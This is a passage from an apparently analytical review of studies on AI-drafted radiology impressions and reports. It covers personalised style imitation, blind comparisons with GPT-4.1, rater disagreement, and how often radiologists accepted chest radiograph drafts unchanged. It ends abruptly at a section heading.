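The preference for one's own impressions was large enough to show clearly with only three physicians. All three are among the paper's authors. With so few readers and no separate scores reported, we can't tell how much physicians vary in this preference, or whether one strict reader accounts for much of the gap. Each physician rated only 12 drafts in their own style. Even if all 36 ratings were independent, the 89% would be compatible with a true rate from about 75% to 96%.

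Drafts and colleagues' impressions scored nearly the same, and the test found no significant difference (P = .41). But the intervals are wide enough that it could have missed a difference of several tenths of a point in either direction.

More seriously, no reader saw a draft without a name in the input, or one of their own cases drafted under a colleague's name. The 89% therefore shows that the drafts were useful, but not that personalisation made them useful. Familiar wording may plausibly have helped, since the drafts contained more factual errors than the readers' own impressions and still did as well as text by colleagues, but a control to test this would have been easy to add. Moffitt Cancer Center's blind comparison of a customised commercial model with a general one comes closer to testing it.

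The code names also worked only for physicians whose reports the model had been trained on. The team tested PEGASUS on 100 reports by 62 outside physicians from a lymphoma trial, using the styles of three Wisconsin physicians. ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences, fell by 29%. Some of that drop reflects the outside physicians' different style, and no physician rated these drafts. Still, a newly hired radiologist would have no code name until the hospital had collected enough of her reports and retrained the model.

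### Methods that came later

In *Style-Aware Radiology Report Generation with RadGraph and Few-Shot Prompting*, published three months later, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe a method that needs only a few examples of a radiologist's writing. It first extracts the content from the image as a list of clinical terms and their relations, in the format RadGraph uses. A language model then turns the list into a report, with the radiologist's examples in its prompt. Because the steps are separate, someone could in principle check the content before the wording. But if the first step misses a nodule, the report will omit it too, while still sounding like the radiologist.

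Clinical raters could not reliably tell these reports from the radiologists' own. They detected the AI in fewer than 25% of cases, according to a later summary by Li, Renner and colleagues (2026) in *Corpus Characterization and Inverse Constitutional Fine-Tuning for Style-Aware Radiology Reports*. This is good evidence that a few examples are enough to imitate a style, but it does not show that a radiologist would edit such a draft less, because a report can sound authentic and still describe the scan wrongly.

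Another approach is to learn from radiologists' reactions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and further training makes highly rated kinds of output more likely. Sun, Leong and Li (2025), in *Coarse-to-Fine Personalized LLM Impressions for Streamlined Radiology Reports*, describe a system that writes a rough impression and then refines it, with such feedback as the last stage. The abstract reads like a proposal. The paper does report results, but none of them isolates the effect of the feedback stage. The styles it demonstrates are for different audiences, such as a brief version and an expert version, so they don't show that the system can imitate an individual radiologist.

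Two radiologists compared 200 of the system's impressions with the originals. They rated 145 as equally accurate, preferred 14 and thought 30 were worse. The team excluded the other 11 because the two could not agree. Sun and colleagues emphasise that 79.5% were at least as good, but the radiologists preferred the original about twice as often as the generated version. In a separate comparison on ten reports, the full system matched the radiologists' wording better than the untuned model it started from (0.420 against 0.385 on ROUGE), but its score for factual consistency fell from 0.68 to 0.612. Ten reports are too few to draw much from, but the result illustrates how a draft can move closer to a radiologist's wording without becoming more accurate.

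Li and colleagues imitated the conventions of a whole collection of reports instead of one person's. They gave a language model pairs of chest radiograph reports and had it list the features each pair shared. They then grouped similar features and removed duplicates to produce written rules on structure, vocabulary, brevity and the expression of uncertainty. They put these rules in the instructions to MedGemma-4B and trained it on 25,245 images with their reports.

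On 2,000 new images, BLEU-4, which counts matching runs of four words, rose from 0.006 to 0.308, and ROUGE-L rose from 0.171 to 0.484. The increase is so large mainly because the untrained model used a different report format, so almost nothing could match, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. They also did not train a version without the rules, which may have added little, since ordinary training on 25,245 reports would have taught the model much of the format and vocabulary. The method is an interesting way to write down a department's conventions, but no radiologist has rated its output, and there is no evidence yet on whether it reduces editing.

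### Editing an AI draft into one's own style

Radiologists could also rewrite unpersonalised drafts in their own words. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, tested how well people do this. Their 81 participants were online volunteers, not radiologists, and wrote texts such as wedding vows, apologies and eulogies.

Each participant chose six tasks from a list of eight. The researchers divided these at random between two conditions. In one, people planned some details and wrote the text alone. In the other, they planned the details, received a draft of about 150 words from an OpenAI model, and edited it until it sounded like them. A program trained to recognise authors then measured how similar the texts were in style.

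Editing moved the texts about half a standard deviation towards the participant's own unassisted writing, and more towards that person's style than towards other people's. But the edited texts were still closer to the AI's style than to their editor's, by about 1.4 standard deviations, and they resembled one another more than unassisted texts did. The participants did not seem to notice, and rated the edited texts as just as true to their personal style as the ones they had written alone.

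The measurement may exaggerate the remaining gap, because each person's unassisted and edited texts were for different tasks. The program may also pick up features of style that people don't care about.

When asked how they would like to write such things in future, 58 people chose to edit an AI draft, 20 preferred to write alone, and three would use the draft as it was. Those who preferred to write alone cared more than the others about originality and less about efficiency and reliability. They did not care more about style or the effort of correcting it. Their concern for originality probably applies poorly to radiology, because referring doctors don't want an original description of a pleural effusion. Radiologists also write thousands of reports in a narrow vocabulary and may know their own habits far better than someone who writes one eulogy.

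If radiologists do behave similarly, they would stop editing once the text felt acceptable and leave in much of the AI's phrasing. The word error rate would then understate how far the draft was from what they would have written unaided. Over time, a department's reports might become more alike without the negotiations that Cincinnati needed for its templates.

### Copied omissions and copied caution

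A model that imitates what a physician writes will also tend to omit what she omits. The training formula does not distinguish a harmless preference for short sentences from a habit of ignoring adrenal nodules. In the invented example, Ben's draft omits the adrenal nodule because Ben usually would. If a physician adds "cannot be excluded" to most of her diagnoses, training also rewards the model for predicting that phrase.

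Tie and colleagues published examples that illustrate this worry. From one set of findings, PEGASUS wrote impressions in the styles of two physicians. Both impressions called an adrenal nodule indeterminate, but one recommended a dedicated CT or MRI scan and the other only suggested following it on future scans. Tie and colleagues note, correctly, that the two give similar diagnoses, but the choice of physician style could mean an additional scan for the patient.

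The drafts for the lymphoma trial show similar differences. One patient's spleen had taken up more tracer than normal. The draft in the first physician's style called this nonspecific, while the draft in the second physician's style called it suspicious for lymphoma. For another patient, the draft in the first style attributed masses in the spleen to lymphoma, but the drafts in the second and third styles did not mention the spleen. These are differences of content by the definitions used for edits, although only a name changed in the input.

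These examples do not prove that the model copied anyone's bad habits, because the team chose a handful of cases to illustrate style and some of the differences could be ordinary model errors. In the adrenal case, the model recommended another scan when writing in the style of the physician who had dictated the original report. He had called the nodule stable and most likely benign, and made no recommendation. The draft may have followed his habits in other reports, or it may just have been wrong. To find out, researchers could count how often each physician recommends a further scan for such nodules, then have the model draft an impression from one set of findings in each physician's style and check whether the drafts show the same differences.

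Copying Ben's habits may do no new harm in this one report, since he would have left out the adrenal nodule anyway, it is still in his findings section, and an impression is supposed to be selective. But a draft that departed from his habits could include findings he would otherwise omit. The radiologists who tested the system by Sun and colleagues preferred only 14 of the 200 generated impressions, but a frequent reason was that the draft included an incidental finding that the original had omitted. A draft that reproduced the original physician's omissions could not have been preferred for that reason. A department that personalises its drafts may therefore lose a second opinion on what to include.

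A drafting system might personalise the style of an impression but standardise its words for certainty. *Exploring the Role of AI in Enhancing Nuclear Medicine Report Impressions* describes a template for ChatGPT-4o with a set list of such words, each tied to a probability (below 10%, about 25%, 50% or 75%, or above 90%). The system could use a list like this for every physician and still write numbered paragraphs for Anna and two sentences for Ben. The list would stop the model from copying a physician's favourite hedge, but the model would still have to decide whether a nodule belongs at 25% or 75%. If it had learned that judgement from one physician's reports, it could still reproduce her caution using the standard words.

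## Moffitt Cancer Center: own, customised and general-model impressions compared blind

In *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions* (Phadke, Suresh and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026), ten doctors compared impressions without knowing where each came from. Between them they read three impressions for each of 200 CT reports on cancer patients at Moffitt Cancer Center in Tampa, Florida. One was written by the radiologist who read the scan, one by a commercial model customised to that radiologist, and one by GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. In the Wisconsin study, no physician compared a personalised draft with one from a model that had not learned anyone's style.

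Rad AI, which sells the customised model, paid for the research. Seven of the 14 authors list the company as an affiliation. According to the article, the funder had no role in scoring the impressions or interpreting the data, but all five authors who ran the statistics are among those seven.

### How the raters chose

Four abdominal radiologists at Moffitt each contributed 50 reports written when no AI tool was drafting impressions there. Rad AI had trained its model on two to five years of each radiologist's earlier reports, excluding the 200 test reports. GPT-4.1 received a prompt with more than a dozen rules for writing a good impression, but no examples. Both systems wrote their impressions from the findings, the reason for the scan and the imaging protocol.

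The four radiologists judged their own 50 cases. Three other abdominal radiologists and three oncologists judged 80 cases each. Every rater picked one favourite impression per case. The counts below are calculated from the differences between groups of votes that Phadke and colleagues report.

| Raters | Original | Customised model | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original radiologists (200 choices) | 105 (52.5%) | 87 (43.5%) | 8 (4.0%) |
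| Independent radiologists (240 choices) | 102 (42.5%) | 105 (43.8%) | 33 (13.8%) |
| Oncologists (240 choices) | 73 (30.4%) | 86 (35.8%) | 81 (33.8%) |

Phadke and colleagues express each gap as Cohen's h, the difference between two proportions after each is converted with the formula 2 × arcsin √p. The conversion gives a gap near 0% or 100% more weight than a gap of the same size near 50%. By convention, an h of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The original radiologists slightly favoured their own text over the customised model's (h = 0.18, P = .07), while the independent radiologists did not (h = −0.03). Both groups rated GPT-4.1 lower, with h above 1 for the original radiologists and nearly 0.7 for the independent ones. No gap among the oncologists exceeded 0.12 or was statistically significant.

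The P value overstates the evidence that the original radiologists preferred their own text. The researchers used a test meant for two separate samples, but the impressions were competing for the same votes. In the 192 cases where an original radiologist chose either the original or the customised version, 105 votes went to the original and 87 to the customised one. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The gap is also much smaller than in Wisconsin, where physicians scored their own impressions well above drafts in their own style, although the two studies asked different questions.

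The independent radiologists preferred the customised model to GPT-4.1 by about three to one, even though it was imitating someone else's style. They weren't seeing their own phrasing, so they were probably responding to habits that abdominal radiologists share, such as keeping an impression short. The original radiologists preferred the customised model by 11 to one. The larger margin may come from seeing their own style, but with four people in one group and three in the other, it may also come from a couple of strict raters. Including a draft in a colleague's style would have helped to separate these two explanations.

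### Longer, more complete and less wanted

The radiologists scored each impression from 1 to 3, and they did not reject GPT-4.1's impressions for being wrong. The table lists the original radiologists' average first, then the independent radiologists'.

| | Original | Customised model | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 41 words | 34 words | 75 words |
| Separate points | 2.9 | 3.0 | 6.3 |
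| Correctness | 2.85 / 2.80 | 2.88 / 2.85 | 2.87 / 2.88 |
| Completeness | 2.87 / 2.73 | 2.74 / 2.66 | 2.95 / 2.91 |
| Conciseness | 2.75 / 2.72 | 2.84 / 2.80 | 1.30 / 1.36 |

GPT-4.1's impressions matched the others on correctness and scored slightly higher on completeness, but both groups of radiologists rated them very low for conciseness. Cutting an average GPT-4.1 impression to the length of an average original would mean deleting 34 of its 75 words. Those deletions alone would produce a word error rate of 0.45, even if the draft contained no mistakes.

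The raters' comments fit this explanation. Raters commented on 150 of their 680 choices. Half of the comments were about the level of detail, 24% were about clarity, specificity or what the impression put first, and 12% were about recommendations or clinical inference. Comments were optional and one person sorted them, so the percentages are only a rough guide to why raters made the other 530 choices.

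A model that learns to be brief from a radiologist's old reports can leave out more than the radiologist would, and the customised model may have done so. Its impressions were on average seven words shorter than the originals, and the original radiologists rated them less complete than their own (P = .0016). The independent radiologists also rated them less complete, but that difference could be chance. They rated the possible extent of harm to the patient slightly higher for the customised impressions than for the originals (1.21 against 1.12 on a three-point scale, P = .03). However, all the harm ratings were low, and one result like that is not surprising with this many comparisons.

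Andrew Del Gaizo, a co-author and a chief medical information officer at Rad AI, said in TechTarget's *Why radiologists prefer domain-specific AI over generic AI* that general models stayed wordy even when prompted to be as concise as possible. But the prompt contained no sample impressions, and Phadke and colleagues acknowledge that better prompting or further training might change the result. Yan and colleagues imitated a radiologist's style from a few examples, so the obvious next test would be to give the general model three or four of each radiologist's old impressions. Until someone does this, the result applies only to GPT-4.1 with this prompt.

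### Raters agreed on length but not on correctness

Two independent radiologists and two oncologists rated each of 40 cases. Phadke and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. The radiologists' alpha was 0.67 for conciseness and 0.30 for completeness, but only 0.03 for correctness. The oncologists' alpha for clinical utility was −0.09.

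Alpha can be near 0 even when radiologists consider most impressions correct. Suppose two radiologists read the same 100 impressions and each calls ten of them flawed, but only one impression is on both lists. They agree about 82 of the 100, the one they both call flawed and the 81 they both call fine. Two people picking ten at random would be expected to agree just as often, so alpha is about 0. At Moffitt, the average correctness scores were all 2.80 or higher, so the radiologists probably agreed that most impressions were correct but disagreed about which ones were flawed.

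This makes "technically correct" a less reliable description of a draft that a radiologist rewrote unnecessarily. The phrase can be true of a batch of drafts, since most radiologists would call most of them correct. For a single rewritten draft, it may mean only that a second radiologist would have left it alone. If one radiologist edits the drafts and another decides which edits were necessary, the first will consider some of the "unnecessary" edits to be corrections.

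Phadke and colleagues attribute the low agreement more to legitimate differences in judgement than to faulty measurement. That is plausible, but they chose not to train the raters or have them practise on shared examples, because they wanted natural opinions. One radiologist may therefore have taken a correctness score of 2 to mean a wrong word, and another a wrong diagnosis. Forty cases are too few to tell these explanations apart.

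Disagreement was also common in a much larger study by Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025). Nine radiologists reviewed reports on 600 chest radiographs, with three reviewers per report. They edited the text directly to correct whatever they thought was wrong, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They wanted to change something in 15.5% of the original reports, which radiologists had written for real patients.

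The three reviewers flagged 671 faulty sentences or omissions, and for 82% of them only one reviewer saw a problem. This share was slightly higher for the original reports (85%) than for the AI reports (80%). Agreement was probably even lower than these figures suggest, because the researchers counted two reviewers as agreeing if they changed the same sentence, even in different ways. In one case, an AI report placed the tip of a new catheter in a vein near the armpit. One radiologist moved it to the neighbouring vein and called the error critical. Another left the position alone but added that the image had cut off part of the chest, which they rated a minor omission. The third changed nothing.

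Three senior radiologists then re-examined every case in which anyone had reported a critical error, and decided by majority vote. The share of AI reports with a critical error fell from 4.7% to 3.1%, and the share of originals fell from 3.0% to 1.2%. Sharma and colleagues suggest that majority voting would leave the comparison between AI and human reports about the same. The gap did change little, from 1.7 to 1.9 percentage points, but AI reports went from having critical errors about 1.6 times as often as the originals to about 2.6 times as often.

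Some of this disagreement could come from the images, since two radiologists may see different things in a faint shadow. Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *RadMatch*, largely removed that source by having radiologists compare one text with another. A language model wrote three versions of each of 100 CT reports, planting up to seven errors in each version. Two radiologists from a group of four then checked each version against the original report. The planted errors were all meant to be clinically significant, but the radiologists rated only 29% of the 1,582 errors they logged as significant, meaning that the error would change treatment or follow-up.

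Radiologists checking a language model's list of differences between residents' and attendings' reports also rejected some entries as matters of style. In a comment collected by Verdone and colleagues, one radiologist dismissed the difference between category 4 and category 4A on the standard breast imaging scale as clinically irrelevant in that case. Category 4 means a suspicious finding, and 4A narrows this to low suspicion. Changing one to the other is a content edit by the usual definition, though at least one colleague would call it trivial.

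### The doctors who read the impression

If radiologists can't agree on what makes a good impression, a department might ask the doctors who use them. At Moffitt, the three oncologists rated GPT-4.1's impressions slightly clearer than the originals (2.92 against 2.79) and about equally useful (2.69 against 2.68). They also thought any harm from GPT-4.1's impressions would be slightly less serious. Many radiologists had voted against these impressions because of their length, but it apparently did not bother the oncologists.

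The oncologists favoured no one source, but they seem to have agreed to some extent about individual impressions. On the 40 cases that two of them rated, alpha for the favourite impression was 0.29, compared with 0.03 for the independent radiologists, though the margins of error are wide.

Radiologists and referring doctors had already disagreed in this way about an older model, GPT-4. Phadke and colleagues cite a study of chest radiographs by Sun, Ong and colleagues (a different team from Sun, Leong and Li). In that study, radiologists rated GPT-4's impressions worse than human ones on every measure, while referring doctors found them more coherent and less harmful.

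Kowalczyk, Ramis and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology Reporting Preferences*, asked a larger group of 579 referring clinicians to rank three versions of a whole report, and 477 replied. A blend of structured layout and narrative was the favourite, with 62.5% of first choices. The purely narrative report got 18.9% and the highly templated one got 18.7%. The templated report also got the lowest marks for appearance and detail. Preferences did not differ significantly between specialties, although the result was borderline (P = .051).

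These results look different from those of Kelsch and colleagues, who found that about half of non-radiologists preferred structured reports with full standard statements. The options each survey offered may explain much of the difference, because people who choose a structured report over free text might well choose a blend if offered one. Neither survey asked whether the doctors understood one version better or treated patients differently after reading it.

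How much detail a referring doctor needs also depends on how well they know the radiologist. A 2018 review, *Radiology reporting*, argues that long and short reports can both work if the two understand each other. But they now meet less often, and with off-site reading they may never meet. A surgeon who has worked with a radiologist for ten years knows that she mentions every adrenal nodule that matters, but if a stranger's 34-word impression leaves out a nodule, the surgeon can't tell whether the stranger dismissed it or never noticed it.

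The preferences of radiologists and oncologists should both count, but on different questions. It makes sense to follow the radiologist on order, phrasing and length, because she spends time editing a badly worded draft. The Moffitt oncologists gave no reason to make her sign 75 words when 40 would do, though they also gave no reason to think a shorter impression helps them. Whether to mention a small incidental finding is different, because the referring doctor and the patient bear the consequences if it is left out. Three oncologists at one cancer centre can't settle that question for an emergency department or a family doctor.

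### An earlier comparison with reports from two countries

Before the Moffitt study, a team led by Google researchers had radiologists compare AI reports with the human originals for chest radiographs from the United States and India (Tanno, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *Collaboration between clinicians and vision–language models in radiology report generation*). Their model, Flamingo-CXR, wrote the findings and impression from a single radiograph. At least half the panel judged the AI report as good as the original or better in 56.1% of the American intensive care cases and 77.7% of the Indian inpatient and outpatient cases. For scans with no relevant abnormality, the figure was 94%.

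The country may have had little to do with this difference. *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models in radiology* (Tanno, Barrett and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, describes the American reports as more detailed and less templated than the Indian ones. A model can match a templated report more easily, and intensive care patients tend to have more to describe. The American radiologists could also consult earlier scans and the patient's history, which the model did not have. All 16 raters in the 2023 version worked in India, so they may have been more used to the Indian style.

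The results in the 2023 version also depend heavily on how the ratings are counted. Two radiologists rated each case. For the American cases, 43% of all ratings judged the AI report at least as good as the original, but in more than 60% of those cases at least one of the two radiologists gave it such a rating. Both figures come from the same ratings, and a reader who saw only the second would think the model had matched or beaten the radiologists most of the time.

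Estimates of human error changed even more between the two versions. In 2023, raters found a clinically significant error in 8.1% of the original reports on abnormal Indian scans. In the 2025 article, the human report had such an error in 38.8% of the Indian cases, including cases where the AI report also had one. Case selection and counting rules may explain much of the increase, but it would be hard to give a single error rate for these radiologists.

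### Recognised text and missing edits

Blinding works only if readers can't guess who wrote each text. Moffitt's original radiologists judged their own cases at least six months after the last scan in the set, which gave them time to forget the details. They could still have recognised a favourite phrase, and if they did, some of their preference for the originals came from loyalty or memory. The customised model imitated their style, which may have made recognition harder. GPT-4.1's impressions were much easier to spot because they were about twice as long and made twice as many points.

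Radiologists seem able to tell many AI impressions from human ones. Ziegelmayer, Marka and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of GPT-4's Chest X-Ray Impression Generation*, asked four radiologists to guess who wrote the impressions for 25 chest radiographs. They were right about the human impressions 87% of the time, but only 61% of the time about those GPT-4 wrote from the findings, the task most like Moffitt's. Impressions they believed to be human scored 18.1 points on average, compared with 13.4 for those they believed to be AI.

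Ziegelmayer and colleagues interpret that gap as bias against AI, but part of it could exist because radiologists guessed "AI" when an impression was poor. GPT-4 wrote some of the impressions from the image alone, and these were both the worst and the easiest to identify. The study did not test whether radiologists recognise their own writing.

The Moffitt raters chose between finished texts, without a worklist to clear or a report to sign. They edited nothing, so their votes do not show how much work any draft would have saved. An original radiologist who chose the customised impression might still have rewritten half of it before signing, while one who slightly preferred her own might have signed the customised one unchanged when busy.

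## Chest radiographs: how many drafts were accepted without edits

Three studies of chest radiographs counted how many drafts radiologists accepted unchanged, which the Moffitt comparison did not. Eun Kyoung Hong, a radiologist then at Mass General Brigham in Boston, and her colleagues published the first in September 2025 (summarised in Radiology Business, *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*). Eui Jin Hwang's team at Seoul National University Hospital published the second that same month (described in AuntMinnie, *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*). In the third, *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) tested a prefilled form at Changi General Hospital in Singapore.

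| Study | The radiologist's task | What counted as acceptance | Accepted unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong | Check a prose draft of the findings | Approval without any revision | 54.6% at the start, 60.2% at the end |
| Hwang | Rate a prose draft | "Acceptable without revision" | 66.8% |
| Changi | Confirm or strike out each suggested finding | Every suggestion confirmed, nothing added | 51.1% |

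The tasks behind these similar percentages differ in what happens if the radiologist does nothing. A radiologist who leaves a prose draft alone has accepted it. At Changi, the radiologist had to accept or reject every suggested finding before finalising the report, which probably led to more rejections. Hwang's raters had no report to finish, so they could mark a draft as needing revision without having to edit it.

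### More approvals in less time

Hong's team had five radiologists read 756 radiographs from a public collection, in seven successive batches, with drafts from KARA-CXR, a research model that writes chest radiograph reports. The drafts covered only the findings, and two other radiologists rated their quality, according to Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025). Between the start and end of the experiment, the share of drafts approved without revision rose from 54.6% to 60.2%, and the average reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds.

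The increase in approvals is small. If all five radiologists read every radiograph and the batches were the same size, each batch produced 540 decisions, and they approved about 30 more drafts in the last batch than in the first. Hong and colleagues called both changes statistically significant but possibly too small to matter in practice.

The extra approvals also explain very little of the time saved. If approving a draft takes 20 seconds less than editing it, approving 5.6 more drafts in every hundred would lower the average time by about one second, but the average fell by 6.5 seconds. The radiologists must have become faster at checking drafts, editing them or using the software.

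Hong and colleagues suggested that the radiologists had grown more confident in the drafts. After a few hundred drafts, a radiologist may have learned which statements the model usually gets right, and may also have stopped rewriting harmless phrases she dislikes. But a radiologist who had begun checking less carefully would also approve more drafts in less time, and a tired one might too. A department that rewarded a rising acceptance rate would therefore reward less careful checking and fatigue as well as learning.

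Easier cases are the least likely explanation for the whole increase. The radiologists approved 68.9% of the drafts for normal radiographs and 52.6% of those for abnormal ones. If those rates had stayed the same, the increase would have required the share of normal radiographs to rise from about 12% in the first batch to about 47% in the last. Random batches of 108 radiographs would almost never differ that much. A smaller shift, or a last batch with more obvious abnormalities, could still explain part of the increase.

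To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to know which drafts were wrong, either by checking them against an independent reference or by planting the errors themselves. They could then track correct and wrong drafts separately.

| Explanation | Approval of correct drafts | Approval of wrong drafts | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned trust | Rises | Stays level | The change survives a day's rest |
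| Weaker checking | Rises | Rises | Radiologists spend less time on the image, even when rested |
| Fatigue | Rises | Rises | Approval drops again after a break |
| Easier cases | Rises | May rise or fall | The trend disappears when each reader gets the batches in a different order |

Mixing in some radiographs without drafts would also help. If the radiologists became faster on those too, practice with the software or the images would explain part of the time saved.

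Hong and colleagues cautioned that approving more drafts did not necessarily affect the diagnostic accuracy of the final reports. This is only partly reassuring, because if the drafts are about as accurate overall as the radiologists, the radiologists could stop checking them and average accuracy would hardly change. The final reports would miss different findings, however, and nobody would catch the model's mistakes. Hong's team called for prospective studies of whether long exposure to drafts changes how readily radiologists accept them.

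### Four radiologists and one nodule

In an earlier experiment by Hong's group, a draft changed what radiologists reported. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study: Generative AI Model Reduces CXR Reading Time by 42 Percent* reports that five radiologists read 758 chest radiographs with and without drafts from the AIRead model. Before seeing the draft for one radiograph, three of the five reported a nodule, a small round spot that can be an early cancer. The draft instead mentioned "scattered pulmonary granulomatous calcifications", which are hardened scars, usually from an old infection. With the draft, four wrote "granulomatous calcifications" and only one still reported a nodule.

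This is a change of content, because a doctor who reads "nodule" may order a CT scan, while one who reads about old scars usually will not. If the draft was right, it spared the patient a scan, but if it was wrong, it led two radiologists to withdraw a correct finding of their own. Both cases would count as successes in a tally of drafts accepted unchanged.

In a subset of 258 radiographs, sensitivity (the share of real abnormalities that the reports mentioned) rose with the drafts from 77.7% to 87.4% for pleural abnormalities and from 56.8% to 74.7% for consolidation, but fell from 86.7% to 80% for nodules. One example can't explain that fall, but it fits the pattern of radiologists dropping nodules from their reports when the draft described them differently or left them out.

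The radiologists also performed more alike with drafts. Their sensitivity for abnormalities ranged from 54.2% to 80.7% without drafts and from 71.1% to 80.8% with them, so the weakest reader gained at least 16.9 percentage points. Specificity, the share of radiographs without the abnormality in which a reader correctly doesn't report it, ranged from 84.9% to 93.4% without drafts. Nobody exceeded 87.3% with drafts, so at least one radiologist raised more false alarms with them than without. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* notes that the corresponding author disclosed an employment relationship with the model's developer.

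### Acceptable, but not as it stands

Hwang's team asked seven thoracic radiologists to rate reports under two criteria. A report met the standard criterion if it was acceptable without revision or after minor revision, and the stringent criterion only if it was acceptable without revision. The radiographs came from 1,539 people in an intensive care unit, an emergency department, a health check-up programme and a public outpatient collection, according to ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026). The team compared AI drafts with radiologists' reports in every setting except intensive care.

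Under the standard criterion, 88.4% of the AI drafts and 89.2% of the radiologists' reports passed, a difference that chance could easily produce (P = .36). Under the stringent criterion, 66.8% and 75.7% passed, a difference much too large to be due to chance. The reports that passed only the standard criterion, 21.6% of the AI drafts and 13.5% of the radiologists' reports, needed only minor revision.

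| Rating | AI drafts | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable without revision | 66.8% | 75.7% |
| Acceptable after minor revision | 21.6% | 13.5% |
| Neither | 11.6% | 10.8% |

The raters would still have edited about one in four of the AI drafts they considered acceptable, compared with about one in seven of the acceptable reports by radiologists. A hospital that looked only at the acceptability ratings would expect AI drafts to be as good as its radiologists' own reports, but more of the drafts would need small changes. Hong, in RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, argues that revising a draft can be at least as burdensome as writing a report from scratch. If she is right, the share of drafts accepted without edits better predicts whether a draft saves work.

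Some of the 21.6% were probably corrections rather than style edits. The AI drafts had a sensitivity of 81.2% and a specificity of 81.0% for radiographs with a referable abnormality, one that calls for further attention. Because the two figures are almost equal, about 19% of the drafts were wrong about whether the radiograph had such an abnormality, whatever the mix of patients. Yet the raters found only 11.6% unacceptable even after minor revision. If both analyses covered the same radiographs, the raters must have passed some drafts that raised a false alarm or missed an abnormality. They may have thought a short correction would be enough, or disagreed with the reference.

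The radiologists' own reports missed far more of these abnormalities (sensitivity 59.4%) but contained fewer false positives (specificity 93.6%). Most of the surveyed radiologists still did not think the AI reports were reliable enough to replace radiologists' reports.

### Radiologists would revise many human reports too

An unedited rate of 67% sounds low only if one assumes that radiologists would leave each other's reports alone. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, had three thoracic radiologists rate reports on 478 emergency patients who had also had a CT scan the same day. The raters did not know who or what had written each report. They used four grades, which show how little "minor revision" has to do with style alone:

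- not acceptable, because of errors in detecting abnormalities that matter
- acceptable after major revision, because of less critical errors or a need for extensive edits
- acceptable after minor revision, for a report that is generally accurate but needs limited edits
- acceptable as it is

Lim had also worked on Hwang's study, but Lim's own study found nearly the reverse. Only 43.5% of the radiologists' reports were acceptable as written, compared with 58.2% of AIRead's drafts. Another team found a third pattern when radiologists rated 150 radiographs from Indiana to evaluate *CXR-LLaVA*, a model that writes chest radiograph reports.

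| Study | AI, no revision | Human, no revision | AI, at most minor revision | Human, at most minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang | 66.8% | 75.7% | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| Lim (AIRead) | 58.2% | 43.5% | 84.5% | 74.3% |
| CXR-LLaVA | 51.3% | 54.0% | 72.7% | 84.0% |

Raters accepted CXR-LLaVA's drafts without revision almost as often as the human reports, but the drafts that failed were harder to repair. They found 22% of all CXR-LLaVA's drafts unacceptable, compared with 12% of the human reports. In the Seoul emergency department, much of the difference between AIRead's drafts and the radiologists' reports came from missed findings. The radiologists' reports mentioned 43.1% of the pleural effusions seen on CT and AIRead's drafts mentioned 68.3%, although AIRead also reported more effusions that were not there.

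The circumstances in Seoul probably made the radiologists look worse than usual. Residents wrote most of the reports before March 2024, and a national strike by trainees then left qualified radiologists to cover the emergency department on top of their normal work. The human reports were also short, with a median of five words, compared with ten for AIRead's. At least one of the five authors works for Soombit.ai, which makes AIRead.

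The unedited rate therefore depends heavily on who rates the reports and which patients they describe. Readers can't judge a hospital's claim that its radiologists accept 60% of drafts unchanged unless they know how often the same radiologists would accept a colleague's report. The rate also varies by model. Hong compared four systems and found acceptability from 28% to 67%, and Lim's team tested five and found unedited rates from 25.3% to 58.2%.

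A large number of ratings can also make such figures look more precise than they are. In another study by Hong's group, radiologists accepted 70.5% of AI drafts and 73.3% of radiologists' reports, each from 8,580 ratings. Huang and colleagues warn in their review that these were repeated ratings by the same readers, not 8,580 separate cases. One reader's dislike of a phrase that the model uses often will affect hundreds of ratings.

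### Singapore: findings to confirm or strike out

The draft at Changi General Hospital was a form. An AI program from Lunit searched each chest radiograph for ten findings, including nodules, consolidation, pleural effusion and pneumothorax. A second program, DeepTek's Augmento, showed each suspected finding as a tag, with a probability and a coloured map of its location. The radiologist agreed or disagreed with each finding, and the software put the accepted ones into a structured report. Radiologists could type in anything else, such as a catheter or a bone lesion.

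Eight radiologists with 9 to 24 years' experience first reported 1,054 radiographs in the ordinary way between November 2023 and January 2024. After a four-week gap, they reported them again with the AI form, which they all had to use.

In the second session, the radiologists agreed fully with the AI on 539 of 1,054 radiographs (51.1%). They removed at least one suggested finding from 492 (46.7%) and added at least one to 33 (3.1%). These counts add up to 1,064, so on about ten radiographs a radiologist both removed and added findings.

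The 51.1% rate of full agreement combines very different results for radiographs with and without suggestions from the system. The system classed 415 radiographs as normal because it found none of its ten target findings, so presumably they had no suggestions to remove. All 492 radiographs with removals would then be among the other 639, which would mean that radiologists removed something from 77% of the radiographs for which the system suggested anything. At least 382 of the 539 full agreements would be cases in which the system suggested nothing and the radiologist added nothing, so acceptance at Changi would mostly have meant agreeing that a radiograph was normal.

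### Why a removal can't be scored

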